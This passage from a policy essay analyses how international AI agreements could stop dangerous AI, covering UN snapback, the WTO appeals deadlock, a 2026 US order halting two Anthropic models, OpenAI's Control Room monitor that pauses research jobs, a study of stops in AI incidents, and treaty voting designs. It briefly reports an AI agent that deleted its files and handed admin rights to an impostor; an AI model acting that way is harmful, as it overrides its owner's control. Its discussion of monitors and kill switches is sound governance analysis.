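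The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. The resolution listed the United States as a participant by name but had no provision for a participant withdrawing. An AI agreement with a similar power should therefore specify who can lose the right to use it, and how.

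Britain, France and Germany made the next attempt on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran gave inspectors full access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the parties did not reach a deal. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed with four votes for and nine against, so nobody needed to use a veto. On 26 September a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won only four votes. The sanctions returned the following evening, New York time.

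Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European states' notification was void because those states had broken the agreement themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. They also treated Resolution 2231 and its restrictions as having ended on 18 October. Russia opposed reviving the committee and expert panel that had overseen the sanctions.

Snapback thus produced a decision that two permanent members opposed, but it could not make them carry it out. One of them, China, is the main buyer of Iran's oil, so its compliance matters a great deal. AI enforcement would have the same weakness if each state had to apply export controls itself. Operating licences that lapse by default, like the expiring rulesets described earlier, depend less on the dissenters' cooperation, because the chips would stop running unless the dissenters found a way to prevent it.

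The procedure also depended on a state choosing to start it. Iran had exceeded the agreement's enrichment limits since 2019, but the Europeans waited six years, partly to keep negotiations going, and acted only when their power to start it was about to expire. Such a deadline can end hesitation, but it may also push states to act at a bad time.

### Blocking appointments instead of decisions

The World Trade Organization (WTO) reverses the default even more strongly. Before 1995, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every member agreed, so the losing state could block it. Under the WTO's rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the state that won, agrees to reject it. The loser can first appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three of its own members to hear a case.

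Appointments to the Appellate Body still need consensus. From 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment, complaining that the body exceeded its authority and missed its deadlines. By December 2019 only one member remained, too few to hear an appeal, and that member's term ended in November 2020. A ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can appeal to a body with no members and leave the case unresolved indefinitely. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports.

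The rule for adopting rulings never changed, but one state made it ineffective by withholding consent to something else the procedure needed, much as Russia closed the North Korea panel while the sanctions remained in force. The European Union and other members have since set up a substitute arbitration system, but it binds only the states that join.

In an AI agreement, the same tactic would work against inspectors' appointments, budgets or visas. States could let officials stay in office until someone replaces them, and fill empty seats by lot from a list approved in advance. Last year's budget could continue if states failed to agree on a new one. An order to stop could remain in force during an appeal, so that the accused would want the appeal body to function. However, the United States had real grievances about the Appellate Body, and a state that cannot block appointments may leave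 the agreement instead.

### Two ways of stopping AI in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to halt access to two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group that included cyber-defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours of receiving it.

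The letter did not detail the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so the government could check the result.

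Restoring access took much longer than stopping it. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

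With a single approver, the government could act quickly, but it did not have to show its evidence to anyone who could refuse. The order was written to apply to foreigners, but it cut off Americans too. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. A temporary power could provide some of this without losing speed. For example, one state might order a stop on Friday evening but have to show its evidence to the other approvers by Monday.

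OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, built for the company's own research, that tracks model workloads and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring models check other models' reasoning and actions, and can pause a job themselves if the risk is high enough. Control Room marks the job as stopped, and the software rejects its next request for model output. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions may not have expired yet.

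Control Room also has a reversed default, so if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until service returns. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier-model research jobs and is expanding to others. The company's public services have separate arrangements.

The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI also owns the computers and employs everyone involved, so nobody has to negotiate. States could copy the mechanism by letting a shared monitor's pause take effect immediately, then voting on whether to continue it. They would still need to agree on which monitor to trust, and a company outside their control would have to run the software.

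### Why most harmful AI systems kept running

Perez, a law professor, studied how often anyone had stopped an AI system that was causing harm. He took 1,480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near misses from 2003 to 2026, and used 80 of them to develop his method. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently classified the other 1,400 under fixed rules, and Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had registered in advance. He excluded 187 cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

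In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. The stops in the other 241 incidents came from several sources.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the developer or another private organisation | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
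| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic or built-in technical stop | 32 |

For each of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez asked what had been missing. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In 506, a technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use. In the other 126, the technology did not exist. Missing technology was much more common among *agentic* systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. It accounted for 30 of the 35 agentic cases in which a stop was possible but absent.

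The overall figures therefore support giving someone clear authority to stop AI systems, but the figures for agents suggest that authority alone would often be useless. Neither result shows whether one party or several should hold that authority, because Perez did not compare incidents by how many people had to agree. None of the cases he describes in detail involves a breach of an international compute limit.

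The study has other weaknesses, most of which Perez acknowledges. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported. In 80% of cases Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. When Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five, another sign that models from rival companies can make the same mistake. The legal share also depends heavily on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable, because he decided close cases against his own argument. The figure would otherwise have been about 86%.

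### Spreading the power to stop

A running AI agent depends on equipment and software that belong to different organisations. Perez lists six places to interrupt it: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Stopping the model does not stop instructions it has already given, and a program that loses one server may start again on another. Cutting the power cannot reverse a payment the agent has already made.

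Perez therefore proposes what he calls plural interruptibility instead of a single kill switch. Anyone who controls a place where an agent can be halted would have a duty to keep a working way to stop it there. A public authority could order emergency stops at the level of infrastructure, such as servers and chips. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence. Perez also calls for backup channels and for plans to contain and repair the damage if a stop fails.

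With control distributed this way, whoever controls the software, the chips or the electricity can stop the training run in the hall of 20,000 chips without the others' consent, because the run needs all three at once. An ally of the accused who controls the power supply can't keep the run going if the chips have lost their licences. An agent spread over several companies' computers is harder to stop, because each company may be able to halt only its own part.

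Giving many agencies the power to require a shutdown does not by itself make them coordinate. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This is a 1-of-n rule, so no agency can block another. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because no dedicated institution supports it. He surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service or to be able to stop one. None of those in force covers the chips or the power supply.

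In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, with measures that matched the severity of the incident. A news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) gives the threshold as annual revenue of at least $500 million, and Perez notes that there is also a compute threshold. A developer that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data.

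The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their consent. The bill would give the June directive a clearer legal basis, but it would not add an independent approver, because all three officials serve under the same president. It also would not cover the servers, chips and power supply, so a developer that refused to cooperate could be difficult to stop.

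A Democratic and a Republican representative introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917, on 23 July (U.S. Congress, 2026). In October, Perez listed the bill as before a House subcommittee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Making it harder to restart than to stop

Aviation regulators need less evidence to ground an aircraft than to let it fly again. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. Each could act within its own territory without the others' consent, and the FAA acted before anyone had established the cause. The FAA's order had no end date, so Boeing could not end the grounding by waiting. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, on condition that each aircraft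 received specified corrections before flying again.

An AI agreement could use the same sequence. Strong signs of a forbidden run might be enough to pause the hall. Before the approvers let it resume, the company would have to show inspectors what the chips had been doing. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the logs. But a company may be unable to prove a negative, such as the absence of a hidden model, and an approver who dislikes the company could keep asking for more tests.

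*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) formally models control over a deployed AI agent, with different thresholds for starting and continuing. People who benefit from the agent and people it harms each contribute from a limited budget, for or against letting it run. Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which favors broad support over wealth. For example, five supporters who give 4 each have a strength of (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 has a strength of 36, so the supporters lead by 64.

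An agent needs a larger lead to start than to keep running. If it needs 70 to start and 50 to continue, a lead of 64 keeps a running agent going but does not start a new one. This gap prevents small changes in support from switching the agent on and off repeatedly.

The gap also makes a stop easier to prolong than to cause. If the supporters give 100, a lone objector has to give more than 50 to stop the running agent. In the next period the agent must meet the higher starting margin, so the objector needs to give only a little over 30 to keep it off. A high restart threshold in an enforcement system has the same effect. If two states can stop a hall and four must agree to restart it, those two states can keep it closed indefinitely.

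Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harms from their model, and let an independent safety limit override any amount of support. Irreversible enforcement responses also need separate treatment. Approvers can undo a mistaken pause, though the company loses time, but they can't restore chips whose fuses they have blown or a model whose only copy they have deleted. Those steps should require the most support, and a pause should preserve the weights and logs so that approvers can still decide what to do with them in a later vote.

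Even an ordinary stop can do damage if it is too abrupt. Operators must shut down chemical plants in a set order, because cutting the power may release the gases they want to contain. A training run can usually resume from a saved copy, so it is a good candidate for a low stopping threshold, but a data center that serves hospitals or a power grid may need time to transfer its work. California's S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider such disruption before a shutdown.

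### Sabotage and coercion

If a stop is easy to trigger, hostile states and thieves can trigger one too. Under a rule that lets any two of five states order a 14-day stop, two rivals can close any company's hall whenever they like, or demand concessions for leaving it open. A thief with two keys can do the same. Where a breakdown also causes a stop, an attacker can force one without any keys by knocking out the control system.

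Signatures prevent the crudest attacks. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. A signature check would have exposed the stranger, but it would not stop a real approver from acting in bad faith.

Honest mistakes would also become more common. If each state again has a 90% chance of backing a justified stop and a 10% chance of backing an unjustified one, about 73 of 900 unjustified requests would win the two votes needed for a temporary stop, while fewer than one would win four. But almost all of 100 justified requests would lead to an immediate stop, compared with about 92 if four votes were required. Even if two states always protected the accused, the other three would order a justified temporary stop 97% of the time, though they could not extend it without a fourth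 vote.

Automatic expiry limits the damage from each mistake. If chips rent for $2 an hour, leaving 20,000 of them idle for 14 days costs about $13 million. The same stop would cost a company with 500,000 chips $336 million, which is still enough for blackmail. Expiry offers little protection if the same two states can order another stop on day 15. They should have to present new evidence for a second stop, or find a third state to join them. An innocent company would then know the longest closure that two enemies could impose, but a guilty one could wait for the stop to expire if its allies blocked an extension.

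Charging for unjustified stops should deter abuse, though experience with public emergency alarms suggests that penalties only partly work. Railways have fined passengers for misusing alarms since their early days, yet Perez notes that one British operator recorded 219 malicious uses in 2018. It is often hard to identify who pressed a public button, but approvers in an enforcement system sign their orders, so a penalty could reach them more reliably if the signatures identify them.

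A penalty can also discourage justified stops. Suppose a stop is worth $30 million to a rival, and reviewers recognise half of all abusive stops. The penalty must then exceed $60 million to deter the rival. If that penalty applied to every mistake, a state that was 90% sure of its evidence would face an expected loss of more than $6 million for a stop meant to protect everyone. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties therefore penalise only abuse. The OPCW council can consider charging an abusive accuser for the inspection. The test-ban council could also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Nobody knows how well these penalties would work, since neither council has had a case.

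Hiding the means of stopping is a worse answer. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. In February 2026, at a station in Somerville, near Boston, riders passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the stop button. He later died. The local transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case proves little, but it suggests that designers should worry about people who fail to act as well as people who act wrongly.

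A later review can correct a bad stop if it is quick and binds the people who ordered the stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court suspended the order as too broad, so the government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt, because the first court had suspended only the original order. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

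A review panel for AI enforcement would therefore need power over repeat orders as well as the original one. It should also have to rule before the temporary stop expires, while it can still shorten the closure. The accused will have little reason to trust a panel appointed by the states that ordered the stop, but if the accused can block appointments, the panel may never sit. Choosing members before any case arises, and having them serve until successors take over, makes both problems less likely.

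## Governing boards: seats, votes and a worked dispute

In an international agreement, the approvers would probably sit on a governing board. Its founders would have to decide who gets a seat, how much each vote counts, what the board leaves to its staff, who appoints the head of that staff, who pays, and whether a member accused of a violation may vote on its own case.

Some of these choices affect enforcement long before a vote, because the staff prepare the evidence and a state that provides most of the budget can threaten to stop paying. Under the test-ban treaty, a member that falls too far behind with its payments loses its vote unless the other members accept that the non-payment was beyond its control, according to CTBTO, the organisation preparing to implement the treaty. That penalty suits a large organisation, but on a board of two it would leave the other member in sole control.

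### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has written one of the most complete proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that would stop states from building AI capable of destroying humanity. The treaty would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations that chips perform), a limit that some 2025 models exceeded. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

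An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its members would be the United States and China, "initially and perhaps ultimately", as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts it, and they would decide by unanimous consensus, a 2-of-2 rule like the dual key in Bosnia. The two states would adopt the budget, fund it in agreed shares, approve inspections and appoint the director of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips and monitor their use.

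Other countries could join and would accept the same limits, but they would have no vote. The council could invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information. They could also recommend amendments, which the council would be free to ignore. If the United States and China agreed to raise the training limit tenfold, the change would take effect even if every other member objected.

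The director would serve for four years, renewable once. The director's one important power would be to immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting posed a security risk. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either council member could block approval. But the draft does not stop a director from issuing a slightly different limit on day 31, and other temporary powers that allow repeat orders have the same weakness.

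Requiring consensus also lets either state bargain over the director's position. The council can recall a director only if both members agree, so one state could protect a director who favoured it. Both must also agree on a successor. The draft has no provision for keeping the old director in office while they argue, so either state could leave the post empty, much as the United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body.

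For declared training runs, the two vetoes favor restraint. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could begin, and either could refuse or demand changes. A deadlock between them would keep the run from starting. The technical body could pause the run later if the model showed worrying abilities.

The same rule would give the American and Chinese governments power over everyone else's AI research. If a German hospital wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, an American or Chinese inspector could block it, for safety reasons or to protect a company at home. The technical body could exempt medical work, but any council member could veto the exemption.

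### An earlier draft with fifteen seats

An earlier version of the treaty spread power much more widely. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and elected states would fill the other ten for two-year terms. Each state would have one vote, and none would have a veto. Ordering an inspection would take eight votes, and appointing or recalling the director would take a two-thirds majority. All member states would share the cost on a scale based on the UN's.

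Under an 8-of-15 rule, eight members would have to refuse an inspection to block it. However, the council could meet only if two-thirds of its members, or ten, attended, so six states could prevent a decision by staying away. A quorum rule can therefore let a smaller group block a decision than the voting rule does. The council could avoid this by counting absent members as present when the subject is an inspection.

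The two drafts also differ on whether a developer can begin a declared run without a response. The earlier draft allowed it if the agency had not replied or asked for more time within 30 days, while the later one requires both inspectors to sign first.

According to its notes, the earlier draft assumes a world in which many governments have recognised the danger. Its acknowledged drawbacks are that a strong central agency requires a lot of trust, and that the United States and China would each give up more autonomy than in an agreement between the two alone. Scher and colleagues chose the two-country agreement. They argue that an agreement is easier to adapt if fewer parties have to approve each change, and they leave room to add other powerful states to the council later, although under a consensus rule each addition would create another veto.

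### Votes in proportion to investment

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a board for a project in which a group of mainly democratic states would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would need an enforcement system too, because its members would agree not to train frontier models outside it. Anyone in a member state who wanted to use more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft, would need the project's permission. MacAskill describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

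The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, to improve the chance that China will join later as an ordinary member.

Members would invest in the project and receive votes in proportion to their ownership share. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Countries that obeyed the limits, including those that had not joined, would share 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

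Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

Two technical measures would support the founders' vote. The project would encrypt its models' weights and give each founder part of the key, so that six founders would have to agree to unlock the weights. Leaders of all the founding states would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has produced AGI.

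MacAskill does not specify whether one founder could use a kill switch without the others. If one could, and each founder had a 5% chance of using it wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 37%. Requiring two founders would reduce this to 7%, if their mistakes were independent. The United States would physically control the data centres on its territory and might disconnect the switches there before anyone used them.

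Requiring members to pay for votes could exclude small states. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members had to raise that sum, the eight smaller founders would owe an average of almost $19 billion each. Only countries that provided more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, so New Zealand could be a founder with a say in major decisions but have no seat.

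### Testing the two-thirds majority

The two-thirds rule for major decisions limits the United States less than it first appears to. The result depends on who buys the shares on sale and which shares count towards the total.

| Which shares count as votes | Total | US share of votes | All nine founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, with countries buying the whole 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
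| Founders' shares and the 10% for countries that obey the limits | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

In the first row, the nine founders together barely reach two-thirds of the votes. The smaller founders average 1.9% each, and if one of them disagreed, the others would need support from outside the group. The United States would need many allies to pass a major decision.

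In the second row, the United States has two-thirds by itself. This would happen if companies bought the whole 23% and the count excluded their non-voting shares. It could also happen on the project's first day, before anyone had bought the 23%, if the count excluded unsold shares. The American share would drop below two-thirds once other countries bought more than one percentage point of the 23%.

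The third row applies if countries outside the project receive profits but no votes. MacAskill's draft treaty text suggests this, because it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members. Other countries would then have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points before the United States lost its two-thirds.

The separate founders' vote would still prevent the United States from acting alone in all three cases, because it would need the votes of five of the other eight founders. Any four of those eight could block a major decision, even though four with average stakes would together own only 7.5% of the project. But MacAskill's draft treaty text omits this safeguard and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. It also omits the kill switches and the divided weights.

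The omission matters for enforcement because the draft text classifies enforcing the agreement as a major decision, along with amending the treaty and deciding which countries are obeying the limits. In the second and third rows, the United States could make all of these decisions alone. For example, it could declare that Japan had broken the rules, cut Japan off from trade in AI, and amend the treaty to make the decision harder to reverse.

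Drafters could fix the arithmetic by counting unsold and non-voting shares in the total. The United States would then always have 52% and could never reach two-thirds alone. But if companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 of the 100 shares would carry votes, and the nine founders would need to be unanimous or find outside support for every major decision. Putting the founders' vote into the treaty would be a better safeguard, since it does not depend on who buys the shares.

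Neither repair would limit the American power to refuse. With 52% of the shares, the United States can block every decision, large or small.

### Intelsat's voting record

MacAskill modelled his project on Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each member's share of the votes depended on its use of international telephone lines. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, which helped the United States because of its traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes.

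Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. But if the members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. As long as the other three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay these decisions for 60 days but not block them.

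An AI enforcement board could use a falling threshold in the same way. Disabling a company's chips might take four of five votes in the first week and three after that. One ally of the accused could not block the response, and two could delay it by only a week. But three states determined to punish a rival would only have to wait. The board could reduce this danger by using the first week for an inspection, so that members had better evidence for the later vote.

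In practice, Intelsat's members made most of their decisions unanimously, and the network covered the whole world by 1969. One possible explanation is that the members compromised because they all wanted the satellites. Another is that the smaller members agreed when they expected to be outvoted. Either way, Intelsat is weak evidence about enforcement, because its members were voting on how to provide a service they all wanted, while an enforcement board has to take something away from one of its members.

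Intelsat also shows that a dominant state will sometimes give up power. The 1964 agreement was temporary and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5% of the votes, however many countries joined. A new agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the US share at 40%. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, had managed the network from the start, but now had to hand management over to Intelsat itself by 1979. The United States had expected to lose influence and accepted this because it cared most about the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, and wanted a quick agreement.

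MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary. Its members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This promise is much riskier than the one made in 1964, because American dominance in satellites was likely to fade as other countries caught up. The Forethought study of Intelsat notes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence over AI if its lead keeps growing. A state with AGI and half the data centres might see no reason to accept a smaller vote.

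### A hidden cluster

Suppose that satellite images and a whistleblower suggest that the United States is hiding a cluster as powerful as 400,000 H100s at a military base. The notes to the fifteen-seat draft estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, a cluster that size would pass the MIRI draft's limit in 40 minutes and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in four weeks. The American government replies that the building holds an intelligence archive.

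| | US–China council | MacAskill's project |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order an inspection? | The US and China together | No procedure; an ordinary vote would need the US |
| Who can block it? | Either of them | The US |
| Who can formally find a violation? | The US and China together | Two-thirds of the votes, which must include the US |
| What can others do alone? | Spy, impose sanctions, sabotage or attack | Withhold chip supplies, keep weights locked, perhaps shut down shared data centres |

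Under the MIRI draft, China would first notify the United States of its concern. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If China was not satisfied, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection of the base. Under Article X, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials from other member states may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The procedure could take less than a week, soon enough to interrupt a four-week training run.

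But an inspection needs consensus, and nothing in the draft stops an accused council member from voting, so the United States could refuse. Even if it agreed, it would also have to approve the inspectors, and it could object to one name after another. The two states are supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors, but these would help only if each list was long enough before the dispute began.

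The director could not order the inspection. The 30-day power covers general limits, and lowering the limit would not reveal what was inside the building. Japan or Brazil could also request an inspection, but neither would have a vote. The council could not formally find that the United States had broken the agreement, because that also requires American consent.

China would still have its own intelligence services. The draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it holds, and forbids all members from interfering with satellites and similar methods of verification. These rules make a cluster harder to hide, but a satellite can show a building's heat and power lines without revealing whether its chips are training a model.

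Article XII then allows China to act without the council. Any member with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits has this aim, so China would not have to prove what the United States intended. Except in an emergency, China should first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. It would also have to limit harm to civilians, explain its targets publicly and stop once the threat ended.

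China could therefore bomb the building without American consent but would need that consent to inspect it, even though inspection is the mildest response and bombing the most dangerous. Under the draft, the United States would also have promised not to retaliate against a measured attack. The council would review the attack afterwards, but China could veto any finding that it had acted wrongly.

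Scher and colleagues include the power to attack because they think deterrence is essential and no treaty could prevent a state from defending itself anyway. The threat also gives an accused state a reason to accept inspectors, since refusing would look like evidence of guilt. This is the best defence of the consensus rule, and the threat would probably work against a small country. It is much less convincing between nuclear powers. A Chinese strike on an American military base could start a war neither side wanted, so the United States might conclude that China was bluffing.

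If the Netherlands were accused, the United States and China could order an inspection together, and the Dutch government would have no vote. The draft would therefore restrain every member except the two most able to build dangerous AI, unless fear of each other restrained them. The two could also agree to ignore each other's violations, and the other members could respond only by acting alone or leaving. A member that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters, and would still be open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

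In MacAskill's project, Japan might be the country that raised the alarm. His proposal has no procedure for inspecting a suspected site, and the United States could block an inspection of the base even if all eight other founders wanted one. If the board treated the inspection as an ordinary decision, the United States could defeat it with 52% of the votes. If the board treated it as enforcement, it would need two-thirds, and the other members could never have more than 48%.

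Using the kill switches here would make things worse, because they would stop the project's shared data centres and leave only the hidden cluster running. Refusing to unlock the project's weights would be more useful if the United States needed them for its secret work, although it might already have copied them from a data centre where they were in use.

The smaller founders would have more influence through trade. The Netherlands has the only company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. All three could threaten to stop exports. Stopping them would slow the next American cluster but not the hidden one, which already has its chips.

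MacAskill's project would be much stricter with a smaller member. Suppose Germany were the suspect. The United States could order an inspection on its own if that counted as an ordinary decision. Punishing Germany would take two-thirds of the votes and, if the treaty included the founders' vote, the support of five founders besides the United States.

### Taking away the accused's vote

One remedy is *recusal*, a rule that a member may not vote on its own case. Its effects differ greatly among the three boards.

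On the fifteen-seat council, recusal would make the procedure fairer but would seldom change the result, because the accused would lose only one vote and the other 14 members could still cast the eight votes needed. In MacAskill's project, recusing the United States would change a great deal. At most 48 points of voting equity would remain, so a two-thirds majority would require 32. The eight smaller founders hold 15 and would need another 17 from other countries. If companies had bought the whole 23%, only 25 voting points would remain, and the eight would need fewer than two more.

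On a council of two, if the accused member had to recuse itself, the accuser would decide alone. China could order inspections of any American site, and the United States could do the same to China. If the accuser could not vote either, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, nobody could decide.

Excluding the accused member from the vote also leaves its allies voting, and they may depend on it for weapons or trade. In MacAskill's project, every other founder cooperates closely with the United States. If the United States were accused, some might abstain, which would have the same effect as voting no if the rule required a share of all eligible votes.

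A two-member council could instead allow inspections without a vote. The MIRI draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each member's territory. If this limit became a right, the United States and China could each carry out up to 20 inspections a year in the other's territory without asking the council. The New START treaty of 2010 is a partial precedent. It gave the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces. Those inspections took place at declared sites, however, and states would be more reluctant to open any building a rival chose.

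A fixed number of inspections would also limit harassment. If China used its visits to spy on American military bases, it would have fewer left to investigate real suspicions. The United States could demand precautions, such as covering unrelated equipment or letting inspectors count chips without reading any data. Scher and colleagues accept that military and intelligence sites may need less intrusive checks than commercial ones.

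### Whether the great powers need vetoes in order to join

Both proposals give the strongest states a veto because their drafters believe those states would not join without one. Scher and colleagues expect countries with large economies and armed forces to sign only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement that China rejected would therefore achieve little, however fair its voting rules were.

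MacAskill makes a similar argument about the United States. He thinks it would dominate AI even without an international project, so a board that gave it a minority of votes would not be a realistic alternative. In his view, some checks on American power are better than none. He also expects allies to have some bargaining power, because the United States needs their machines, chips and researchers.

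These arguments give strong reasons to offer the main AI powers something in return for joining. A treaty without those powers could not restrain them, as the failure of the Baruch plan showed for nuclear weapons. But the arguments do not show that the powers need a veto over every stage of enforcement, including inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that major powers do not need a veto over inspections to join a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite it as the model for their challenge inspections, but they reverse its most important rule, which lets an inspection go ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The United States and China both accepted the convention's rule when they joined in 1997. They may have expected that nobody would use the procedure, and so far nobody has. They would probably bargain harder over AI, which both consider far more important to their future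 power than chemical weapons. Even so, negotiators could start with the convention's rule and make each state argue for any exception, instead of offering a veto over inspections in the first draft.
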